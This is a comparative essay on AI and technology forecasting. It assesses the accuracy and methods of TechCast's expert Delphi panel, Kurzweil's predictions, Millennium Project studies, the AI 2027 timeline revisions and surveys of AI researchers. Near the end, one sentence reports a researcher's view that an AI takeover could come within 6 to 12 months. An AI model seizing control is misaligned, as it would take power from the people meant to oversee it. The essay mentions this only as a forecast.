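# TechCast Global compared with other futurist and AI forecasting efforts

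## How TechCast makes its forecasts and how they have turned out

TechCast Global is an online forecasting service that asks a panel of experts when new technologies will come into wide use. William Halal, a management professor (now emeritus) at George Washington University, launched it in 1998 and has led it since. It has at times been called TechCast LLC and the TechCast Project. It covers several dozen technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), fish farming and Moon bases.

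Other AI forecasts come from four kinds of sources. Groups such as the Millennium Project, an international think tank, run structured expert surveys called Delphi studies. Individual futurists, of whom Ray Kurzweil is the best known, publish predictions under their own names. Academics survey AI researchers. On forecasting platforms and markets such as Metaculus, many people give numerical forecasts on precisely worded questions and build up a track record.

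TechCast mainly forecasts dates. A date forecast names the most likely year of an event, sometimes with a margin of error, such as "about 2020, plus or minus five years." A probability forecast gives the chance that an event happens by a stated date, such as a 20 percent chance by 2020. The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen by the stated date, a 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 and an 80 percent forecast scores 0.64. Date forecasts are harder to score. A forecast of 2020 is off by three years if the event happens in 2023, but if the event still has not happened, the size of the error is unknown. A margin of "plus or minus five years" also means little until the forecaster explains how often events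 should fall within it.

### The Delphi method and TechCast's version of it

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to get a group's judgment without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organizers then circulate a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and each expert may revise their answers. The cycle repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the rest, and the exchange of reasons lets one well-informed person persuade the group. The known weakness is that experts may also move toward the middle answer simply because it is the middle, and a panel can converge on a wrong answer.

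Halal (2006), in *Technology’s Promise*, described TechCast as an improved Delphi, the improvement being a written briefing that every expert reads before answering. The article appeared in the magazine of the World Future Society, a membership body for people interested in the future. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Editors scan the scientific literature, the media and other sources for technologies worth forecasting.
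2. They write up each one as a set of trends driving it and trends opposing it, with data on current use. They also define the event to forecast, usually the point at which 30 percent of the potential market has adopted the technology. Halal chose that adoption level because new technologies, in his view, usually enter the mainstream there.
3. Experts read the briefing online and enter the most likely year, the eventual size of the market and their confidence in their own forecast. They can add comments.
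4. The site combines the entries and updates the published result with each new one. The experts see the results, and the survey repeats every year or so.

With its running updates, this is close to what later practitioners call a Real-Time Delphi, an online version without fixed rounds.

Halal argues that the briefing absorbs the available trend data and quantitative forecasts, leaving the experts to judge only what remains uncertain. It also gives a mixed panel a common set of facts, but it lets the editors influence the results a good deal. In *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030*, a study of automation and jobs, Halal, Kolber and Davies (2016) cited a figure of 44 percent for routine work's share of US employment. They then scaled their job categories to add up to 100 percent, and the experts read that routine work made up about 35 percent of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich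 countries. The adjustment may be reasonable, but the editors made it, and every expert started from the adjusted figure.

TechCast's accounts of its method say only that the site combines the entries automatically, but it appears to use a mean rather than a median. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, a column on the project, gives standard deviations, which measure spread around a mean. It also argues that individual biases cancel out because they usually follow a normal distribution. *The Coming Internet* (Halal, 2020) reports averages for a panel's views on online security and virtual worlds.

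The choice between mean and median matters when a panel splits, as this one did. On when the internet would become secure, ten experts gave years averaging about 2027, and eight gave years averaging much later than 2040. If the late group's average were 2045, the mean of all eighteen answers would be 2035, a year that perhaps nobody on the panel had in mind. The median would fall between the ninth and tenth answers, both in the early group. Halal instead sided with the early group and announced a forecast of about 2027, citing the past successes of the technology writer George Gilder, who expected blockchain to make the internet secure.

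### From a university survey to a small panel

TechCast's method predates its website. During the 1990s Halal ran the George Washington University Forecast, a Delphi-style survey conducted by mail. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* (Halal, Kull and Leffmann, 1999) compared four rounds of the survey, which spanned eight years and covered 85 technologies. Respondents estimated the year of each advance, its probability, the size of its market and the nation that would lead. TechCast kept the year and market size, but later replaced the probability with the expert's confidence, which is vaguer and so harder to check.

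The website began with about 100 experts. Davies and Halal (2015), in *Strategic Technology and Social Forecasts*, reported a panel of 130, and the jobs study reported 150 a year later. Fewer people contribute to each forecast, because experts answer only in fields they know. In 2006 Halal counted about 50 or more sets of answers, well above the dozen he considered enough for a reliable Delphi study. The 2020 internet study received 17 or 18 answers to its question on security.

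TechCast's last published panel forecast appears to be one from January 2023. Halal (2023), in *From Doom & Gloom to Optimism & Hope*, asked when worldwide pessimism about climate, pandemics and other threats would lift, and got 15 replies. He conceded that this was fewer than he would like, but wrote that anything over 12 gives a good approximation. The answer was about 2027, with a 66 percent probability. The margin is three years in the summary but five in one statement of the results. Halal (2025) still listed TechCast as an affiliation in June 2025, so the project has not formally closed, but an occasional study with 15 replies is rather different from a regularly updated panel of 130.

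### The National Research Council's review

The most thorough outside assessment is *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. The council's committee considered what an ideal system for continuous technology forecasting would look like and compared three existing systems with that ideal: TechCast, the British government's Delta Scan, and X2, a platform from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California.

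The committee liked TechCast's simplicity. The system needed few resources, experts could take part from anywhere, and about half were from outside the United States. Results updated immediately and were easy to read. The administrator kept the experts engaged by often asking new questions. The committee also credited TechCast with putting numbers on timing, impact and confidence, which the other two systems did much less.

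The committee criticized the parts of the process that outsiders cannot see. Administrators chose the topics and did not disclose how they screened or analyzed them. Experts were invited or volunteered, but the criteria for joining the panel were unclear, even though its makeup strongly influenced the output. The committee found no apparent process for reducing bias. TechCast worked only in English and did not publish the signposts readers needed to tell whether a forecast was on course. The product was "a single view of the future synthesized by the system operator."

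The studies of 2020 and 2023 support that last complaint. In both, part of the panel doubted that the event would ever happen, and Halal overruled them, citing the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase about failures of nerve or imagination. The jobs study is a fair counterexample. Halal argued that new kinds of work would grow, his two co-authors argued that automation would cut employment by at least 20 percent, and the experts read both cases before answering.

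The committee's overall verdict was that TechCast "partially meets" the attributes of an ideal system. It gave TechCast the same rating on five of six characteristics and "limited" on the sixth, processing tools. Publicity has made the review sound more favorable. *TechCast Global*, a Live Forever Club directory entry, says the National Academies cited TechCast as "one of the best foresight systems available," and a stronger version of the claim says the Academies ranked it among the top three. The committee did not rank the systems. It picked three because each covered several fields, drew on many experts and gave the committee access to the system and a senior member of staff. It included X2 because the study's sponsor asked for it. All three systems received the same overall verdict, and the only "largely meets" in the comparison went to Delta Scan, for its data output. The committee's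 actual praise was that any of the three could serve as the foundation for a more robust system.

The committee did not test whether TechCast's forecasts had come true.

### The claim of a three-year error

In 2006, after 15 years of using the method, Halal put the margin of error for TechCast's forecasts at three years. By 2016 the project's figure was "+1/-3 years" for forecasts made ten years ahead. The jobs study attributes this figure to a paper Halal published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2013.

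The original figure rests mainly on how far successive forecasts differed from one another, which is a measure of consistency. KMWorld reported that "variation among forecasts averages +/- 3 years." A panel that predicted hypersonic airliners for 2020 in every survey would show no variation, but it would be wrong because there are still no hypersonic airliners. Halal found the agreement compelling because the panel's members had changed over the years. But new members read briefings from the same editors, and the briefings could include TechCast's earlier results. The jobs study lists two of these results among its background data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the procedure rather than independent judgment.

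The spread is also wider than "three years" suggests. The column reports a standard deviation of 4.3 years, so if the distribution is bell-shaped, only about half of the forecasts would fall within three years of the average.

The second piece of evidence, which does concern accuracy, is Halal's report that several technologies had arrived within roughly three years of the forecast date. Neither the 2006 article nor the column names them or gives their number. Even with a full list, an error measured only on technologies that arrived would leave out those that didn't. Suppose a panel forecasts ten technologies for 2020. Four arrive, each two years off, and six are still missing at the end of 2026. The average error among the four is two years. Counting the other six as six years late, the least they can be, raises the average to 4.4 years, and it will keep growing while any are missing.

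TechCast also claims that its process cuts uncertainty from 100 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. In *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, a set of slides for a talk, Halal (2016) attributes 30 to 40 percent of the reduction to the background data and a similar amount to the expert survey. This claim cannot be tested because the starting point is 100 percent by definition and TechCast gives no unit of uncertainty.

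### Nine forecasts against events

The dated forecasts are a better guide. The table compares nine of them, taken from the 2006 article and the 2016 slides and jobs study, with what had happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the world is on the internet | 2016 | 2019 ± 2 | Hit. The share passed one half in 2018 or 2019, depending on the estimate. |
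| Quantum computers are available commercially | 2006 | 2021 ± 5 | Hit. IBM and others were selling access by 2019. |
| Most security systems rely primarily on biometrics | 2006 | 2010 ± 2 | Miss. Passwords, cards and keys were still the norm in 2012. |
| A first "space cruiser" flies 50–100 miles up | 2006 | about 2014 | Late. Virgin Galactic's test pilots passed 50 miles in 2018, and paying passengers followed in 2021 on a rival craft. |
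| Hybrid cars reach 30% adoption | 2006 | 2012–2018 | Miss. Hybrids were a few percent of new cars worldwide in 2018. |
| Hypersonic planes fly 30% of long flights | 2006 | 2020 | Miss. None is in passenger service. |
| Alternative sources supply 30% of world energy | 2006 | 2020 ± 5 | Miss. Fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths in 2025. |
| Unemployment in OECD countries reaches 10% | 2016 | 2021 ± 3 | Miss. It peaked below 9% in 2020 and was near 5% from 2022 to 2024. |
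| Automated roadways carry 30% of highway traffic | 2006 | 2025 ± 5 | Open until 2030, but almost no such roadways exist. |

Nine forecasts are too few for a meaningful hit rate, and both hits come with caveats. Close to half the world was already online in 2016, so the internet forecast extended a steady trend by three years. The quantum forecast is correct if judged by the article's text, which says "available commercially," but it fails badly if judged by the 30 percent adoption level used in the article's summary chart. TechCast did not publish resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened, so readers have to choose which standard to apply.

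The technology forecasts that missed were all too early, several by well over three years. Hypersonic travel is at least six years late and still not in sight, and the same article forecast a Moon base and humans on Mars by about 2025. Most of the overdue technologies need new fleets, roads or power plants, which take decades to build and replace even when the technology works. The same briefing method seems to have worked better for products that could spread over networks and devices people already had, although forecasts in software-heavy fields could also miss, as happened with biometrics.

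One forecast in the table can be given a rough Brier score. The experts were 61 percent confident that OECD unemployment would reach 10 percent around 2021. If that means a 61 percent chance that it would happen between 2018 and 2024, the score is 0.61 squared, or 0.37. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.25.

### What TechCast forecast about AI

TechCast's main AI forecast in 2016 was that "weak" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, would replace routine knowledge work by about 2025, plus or minus six years, in a market eventually worth about $700 billion. The jobs study gives the adoption level for this forecast as 30 percent of routine knowledge work.

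The band runs from 2019 to 2031, so the forecast is still open. Its central year has proved a good guide to when AI would start doing office work in earnest, which was far from obvious in 2016. It is harder to tell whether AI has replaced 30 percent of such work. No standard statistic measures this, and an employer who gives AI a third of each clerk's tasks has not necessarily replaced a third of the clerks. In January 2023 Halal restated the forecast with a vaguer event and a narrower range of dates, saying AI would pass its "critical takeoff point" about 2025, plus or minus two years. On any ordinary reading AI did take off in that period, but ChatGPT had appeared some weeks before he restated the forecast, and he did not say how to measure "takeoff".

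Halal's 2016 slides also gave "Singularity Arrives" a 51 percent probability. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and sets off change that people can no longer follow or predict. It was on a list of "wild cards," unlikely or disruptive events that the panel rated for probability and social impact. The panel considered it more likely than a major cyberattack (34 percent) or the spread of drug-resistant superbugs (37 percent). None of the wild cards had a date, and a 51 percent chance by 2030 is a very different forecast from the same chance by 2200. Neither this forecast nor the 16 percent for a global pandemic, made four years before Covid-19 spread, can therefore be scored.

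A third AI date from the same talk has caused some confusion. Cooper reported in *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience* that Halal expected general AI comparable to humans by 2040. Halal may well have endorsed that date aloud, but the slide lists "General AI comparable to humans ~ 2040" under background data, which the editors had gathered. It appears next to Kurzweil's prediction about the power of a $1,000 computer, and the panel's own forecast is given separately underneath. The 2040 date should therefore not count as a TechCast panel forecast of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

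In the jobs study, the experts answered a broader question about how work in 2030 would divide among manual, routine, professional and creative jobs, and how many people would have no job or live on a guaranteed income. Their answers pointed to "muddling through," with a period of turmoil but relatively few net job losses. The forecast can be checked in 2030.

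## Delphi studies, the World Future Society and Ray Kurzweil

TechCast's question about work in 2030 resembles one the Millennium Project has asked its experts. Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon founded this think tank in 1996, and it runs its studies through local groups, called Nodes, around the world. Gordon had used the Delphi method since its early days. In 1964 he and Olaf Helmer reported a RAND study that, according to the National Research Council, asked participants which scientific breakthroughs were both urgent and feasible within 50 years.

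### Real-Time Delphi and the Millennium Project

The rounds of a traditional Delphi can take months. Real-Time Delphi, which Gordon helped develop in the 2000s, replaces the rounds with a single online questionnaire. Participants rate items or estimate numbers and give their reasons. They can see the group's current result and other people's reasons, and can change their own answers right away or later. The Millennium Project (2024) let participants in its AGI survey return as often as they liked until the deadline.

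The format is quick and cheap, but participants don't all get the same information. People who answer on the first day see almost nothing from the group, while those who answer in the last week see a nearly settled result before giving their own estimates. An early participant who never comes back has in effect filled in an ordinary survey. In a traditional Delphi, everyone gives a first answer independently.

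The project's main work on AI and jobs is *Work/Technology 2050*, a set of three scenarios it published in 2019. One describes a mixed outcome, another political and economic turmoil, and the last a world in which people no longer need jobs and pursue their own interests. The scenarios drew on a Real-Time Delphi in which about 300 experts gave an average forecast of roughly 24 percent global unemployment in 2050 if societies did not change how they organize work. This is one of the project's few numerical forecasts about AI, and nobody can score it until 2050. If it proves wrong, the panel could still argue that societies had changed how they organize work.

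The Millennium Project's recent studies of AGI governance contain even less that can be scored. Its *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025) describes three phases of work, the first of which collected the views of 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere on 22 questions. Slides from The Millennium Project (2023) show that the team interviewed only about 25 of them and documented the views of the other 30. The University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* summarizes the main conclusions, which concern policy: there is little time to set up governance, limits on research may be necessary, and enforcement may require extraordinary powers, potentially including military ones.

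Phase 2 was a Real-Time Delphi with 335 participants from 65 countries. It covered 41 possible requirements for global AGI governance and five models for an international authority. The organizers recruited diplomats, lawyers, politicians and ethicists as well as AGI experts, a mix that suits a study of institutions better than a forecast of technology. *Expert Panel Evaluation Results*, a third-party web page, reports how many of 229 respondents thought each model would be effective. In one model, a human-led body makes the strategic decisions and narrow AI systems carry out particular governance tasks. Phase 3 added five scenarios.

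A panel's rating of such a model as "very effective" can be shown to be correct only if a government builds the institution. The invitation to the survey, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), comes closest to giving a date. It noted that some experts thought AGI possible within five years, but this was a premise of the study, not a result. Other Delphi work on AI has a similar aim. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts which risks matter most, how severe they could become and who should deal with them.

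### Experiments on Delphi's accuracy

With so few scored forecasts, the evidence on Delphi comes mostly from experiments, which Rowe and Wright reviewed in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups outperformed "statistical groups", which average the answers of people who respond once without contact, in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They outperformed groups that simply met and talked in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group procedures.

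The comparison with statistical groups supports Real-Time Delphi and TechCast, since an ordinary expert survey is essentially a statistical group. But the tally shows only which method did better, not by how much, and Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory versions differ from the original method in ways that make their results hard to generalize. RAND's own 1968 experiments, in which students in Los Angeles answered the kind of questions that an almanac can answer, are typical of this problem.

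On such a question, somebody in the group may know the answer or a good way to estimate it, and feedback can spread that knowledge. But nobody on a panel knows what unemployment will be in 2050, and if most members share a mistaken assumption about AI, feedback may make them more confident in it. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, also noted that there were few validation studies and that many of them left out relevant conditions. The experiments support asking experts twice instead of once, but they provide almost no evidence about accuracy over several decades.

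### The World Future Society and its magazine

Edward Cornish founded the World Future Society in 1966, and its magazine, *The Futurist*, first appeared the next year. The magazine took no position on what the future would or should be like, and the University of Michigan Library describes its aim as being a "neutral clearinghouse of ideas." It could therefore publish both optimists and pessimists about AI without giving the society a forecast of its own to defend. Halal sat on the society's board and published TechCast's results in the magazine, so TechCast came out of this community, although it was unusual there in regularly attaching years to its forecasts.

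The society's influence later shrank. In *Asleep at the wheel* (2008), a futurist who credited the society with making many later projects possible criticized it, calling its conferences both an achievement and evidence of its underlying weaknesses. The magazine stopped printing in 2015 and continued online, according to Wikipedia's *World Future Society*.

Many futurists would say that scoring forecasts for accuracy misunderstands their purpose. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) explained that consultants offer a range of possibilities to stimulate thinking, that their forecasts often belong to the client, and that clients act on a forecast long before anyone can check it. The National Research Council likewise judged a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions. This is a fair defense of scenarios as a planning tool, but it leaves clients with little way to tell whether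 a forecaster is good or just persuasive.

Hines still looked for a track record. The best-known check of the magazine was Cornish's own, from 1997. He checked 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue and counted 23 hits and 11 misses, a 68 percent success rate. Hines compared this with 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had made in the 1990s. He rated 66 percent of them "on track" and found the two figures amazingly close. But the figures measure different things, because Cornish counted events that had happened, while Hines judged whether events still looked plausible with 16 years to go. More than a dozen other futurists scored the same list lower, averaging 3.42 out of 5 compared with his 4.05.

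The year 2025 has passed, and several of the "on track" forecasts failed. Advanced countries do not all vote online, fuel cells are not a predominant source of power, and Antarctic icebergs are not used to water dry coasts. The AI forecasts did better. One was that AI would "flower" as an aid to professionals, a doer of routine tasks, a checker of software and a teaching tool, which describes 2025 well. Another was that expert systems would mimic or surpass human learning, though Hines doubted they would surpass it. Machine learning advanced enormously, but through neural networks, which learn from data, rather than expert systems, whose rules people write by hand.

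An outside panel graded a similar set of forecasts more harshly. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that reviewers judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Hines later regraded the list and found a 49 percent success rate. The success rate was about 80 percent for computers and communications and below 50 percent in every other field. This fits TechCast's record, where forecasts that depended on new vehicles and power plants did badly. The 80 percent rate does not justify the same confidence in AGI forecasts, because cheaper chips and faster networks continued trends already visible in 1967.

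### Kurzweil's exponential trends

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and one of the society's prominent contributors, has been much more willing to name dates. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) starts from his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially because engineers use the latest information technology to design the next generation. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it produces another. Kurzweil traces this exponential curve back to the US census of 1890.

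Exponential growth makes some dates easy to forecast. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so a forecaster who misjudges the computing a task needs by a factor of two is off by only one year. To forecast human-level AI this way, the forecaster must also estimate how much computing the brain does and assume that the right software will follow once the hardware is cheap enough. The growth curve doesn't support either the estimate or the assumption. The National Research Council warns more generally that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change.

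In a 1980s book, Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998; one did in 1997. For human-level AI, he predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges will be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He expects the singularity in 2045. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?* (2020) reports that he described it as people merging with their computers. That is narrower than the runaway change the word usually refers to, since AI could far surpass people without any merger.

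The most thorough scoring covers Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil counted 147 predictions and graded them himself. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Nine people recruited online made 531 assessments, and a separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collected points for good works, made another 204. Armstrong later organized a similar assessment of the book's predictions for 2019.

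| Predictions for | Judged by | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Timing explains little of the gap for 2009. Kurzweil's 86 percent includes 12 predictions he called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Without them his score is still 78 percent. Armstrong also gave him two extra years, until the end of 2011.

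Most of the gap comes from how the judges interpreted the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry," and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. Armstrong, in a companion post also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, told volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and to give no benefit of the doubt. The volunteers may have wrongly marked some predictions false, since some of them probably didn't know about recent products, as readers of the post suggested.

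The number of predictions is also somewhat arbitrary. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Many of the predictions depend on the same trend in computing power, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The programmer Dan Luu, using a stricter standard, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. The volunteers' figures seem the fairest, because several people with no stake in the result applied written rules to every statement. Their success rate of 30 to 42 percent is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but far below 86 percent.

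Kurzweil's accuracy also varied by field, which matters for AI but doesn't show in the average. Five of the 2019 predictions, mostly about virtual reality and simulated touch, were rated "false" by every volunteer who assessed them. A reader rereading Armstrong's 2013 post in 2020 observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, some only just in time.

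The briefing for TechCast's 2016 AI forecast quoted Kurzweil, so his forecasts and TechCast's are not independent. If they agree about AI, it may be partly because the panel had read him.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Forecasters still extrapolate trends in AI, but they now have direct measurements of what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became widely known for a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later because each of them also gave some probability to much later dates.

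The group has since checked and revised its forecasts in public. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

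The model had relied on time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how long the gain in speed takes to double, then extends that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The new method changed their forecast dates only slightly.

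Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

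The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), then extended several trends.

| Trend or model | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
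|---|---|
| AI's "research taste," or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported speed-up of staff who use AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

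The five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rest on data from Anthropic, and the full model depends directly on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With AI's share held at 80 percent, that range gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.2 to 2.4. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves.

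The report also revealed a large error in the group's own model. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. Lifland and colleagues pointed out the error themselves and looked for its causes but reached no firm conclusions. Progress came sooner than the model predicted, whereas most of TechCast's and Kurzweil's misses came from predicting progress too early.

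*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to the report and the new forecast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought very rapid progress could come soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained skeptical.

The forecast is due in a year but may not be simple to score. No company is likely to dismiss all its researchers just to show that it could, so judges will have to infer what a company would prefer. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause or slow frontier development. If it does so in time, their forecast will no longer apply.

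## Surveys and standing panels of AI experts

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who study the question full time, which most AI researchers do not. Among the 2,778 researchers who answered a 2023 survey, only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. But AI researchers know the technology, and a survey can reach thousands of them, while TechCast reached dozens.

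### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 survey. The researchers contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, around 20,000 people, and 15 percent took part.

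A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. When Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace replied to such doubts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, noting that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts did measure one bias. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than the others, so the survey's dates are later than a fully representative sample would give.

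For questions about timing, half of the respondents estimate the chance that AI will be able to do something within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimate the number of years until the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both forms describe the same beliefs, so they should produce the same forecasts, but respondents given fixed periods put human-level AI 34 years away, while those given fixed chances put it 17 years away. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

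Either way, each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fit a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent. If half of the respondents gave a 90 percent chance by 2040 and the other half gave 10 percent, the headline date would be 2040, even though no respondent gave a 50 percent chance by that year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

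### Human-level AI by 2047, but all jobs only by 2116

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

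| 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The respondents expected full automation of occupations 69 years later than machines that can do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two should therefore arrive together. The gap is not peculiar to one sample, since it also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

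Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of specific jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Only respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some people had estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions, or had thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

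*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a later review, makes the gap look easier to explain than it is. It compares full automation with a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." The survey set a much higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

The 2047 and 2116 dates are answers to nearly the same question, so quoting only 2047 means choosing one of them. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have revised their views after a product surprised them, which doesn't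 suggest much foresight. Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters, citing the effects of wording and the wide disagreement on many questions.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but seems to have released the results only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes them in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." A delay of 21 months is a serious weakness in a field where forecasts can shift by 13 years in little more than a year. TechCast's site, despite its faults, updated its results with every new answer.

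### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started a panel in 2025 that avoids this delay. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this standing panel, known as LEAP, which answers new questions roughly every month. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

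Because members stay on the panel, the institute can tell whether a shift in the average forecast comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

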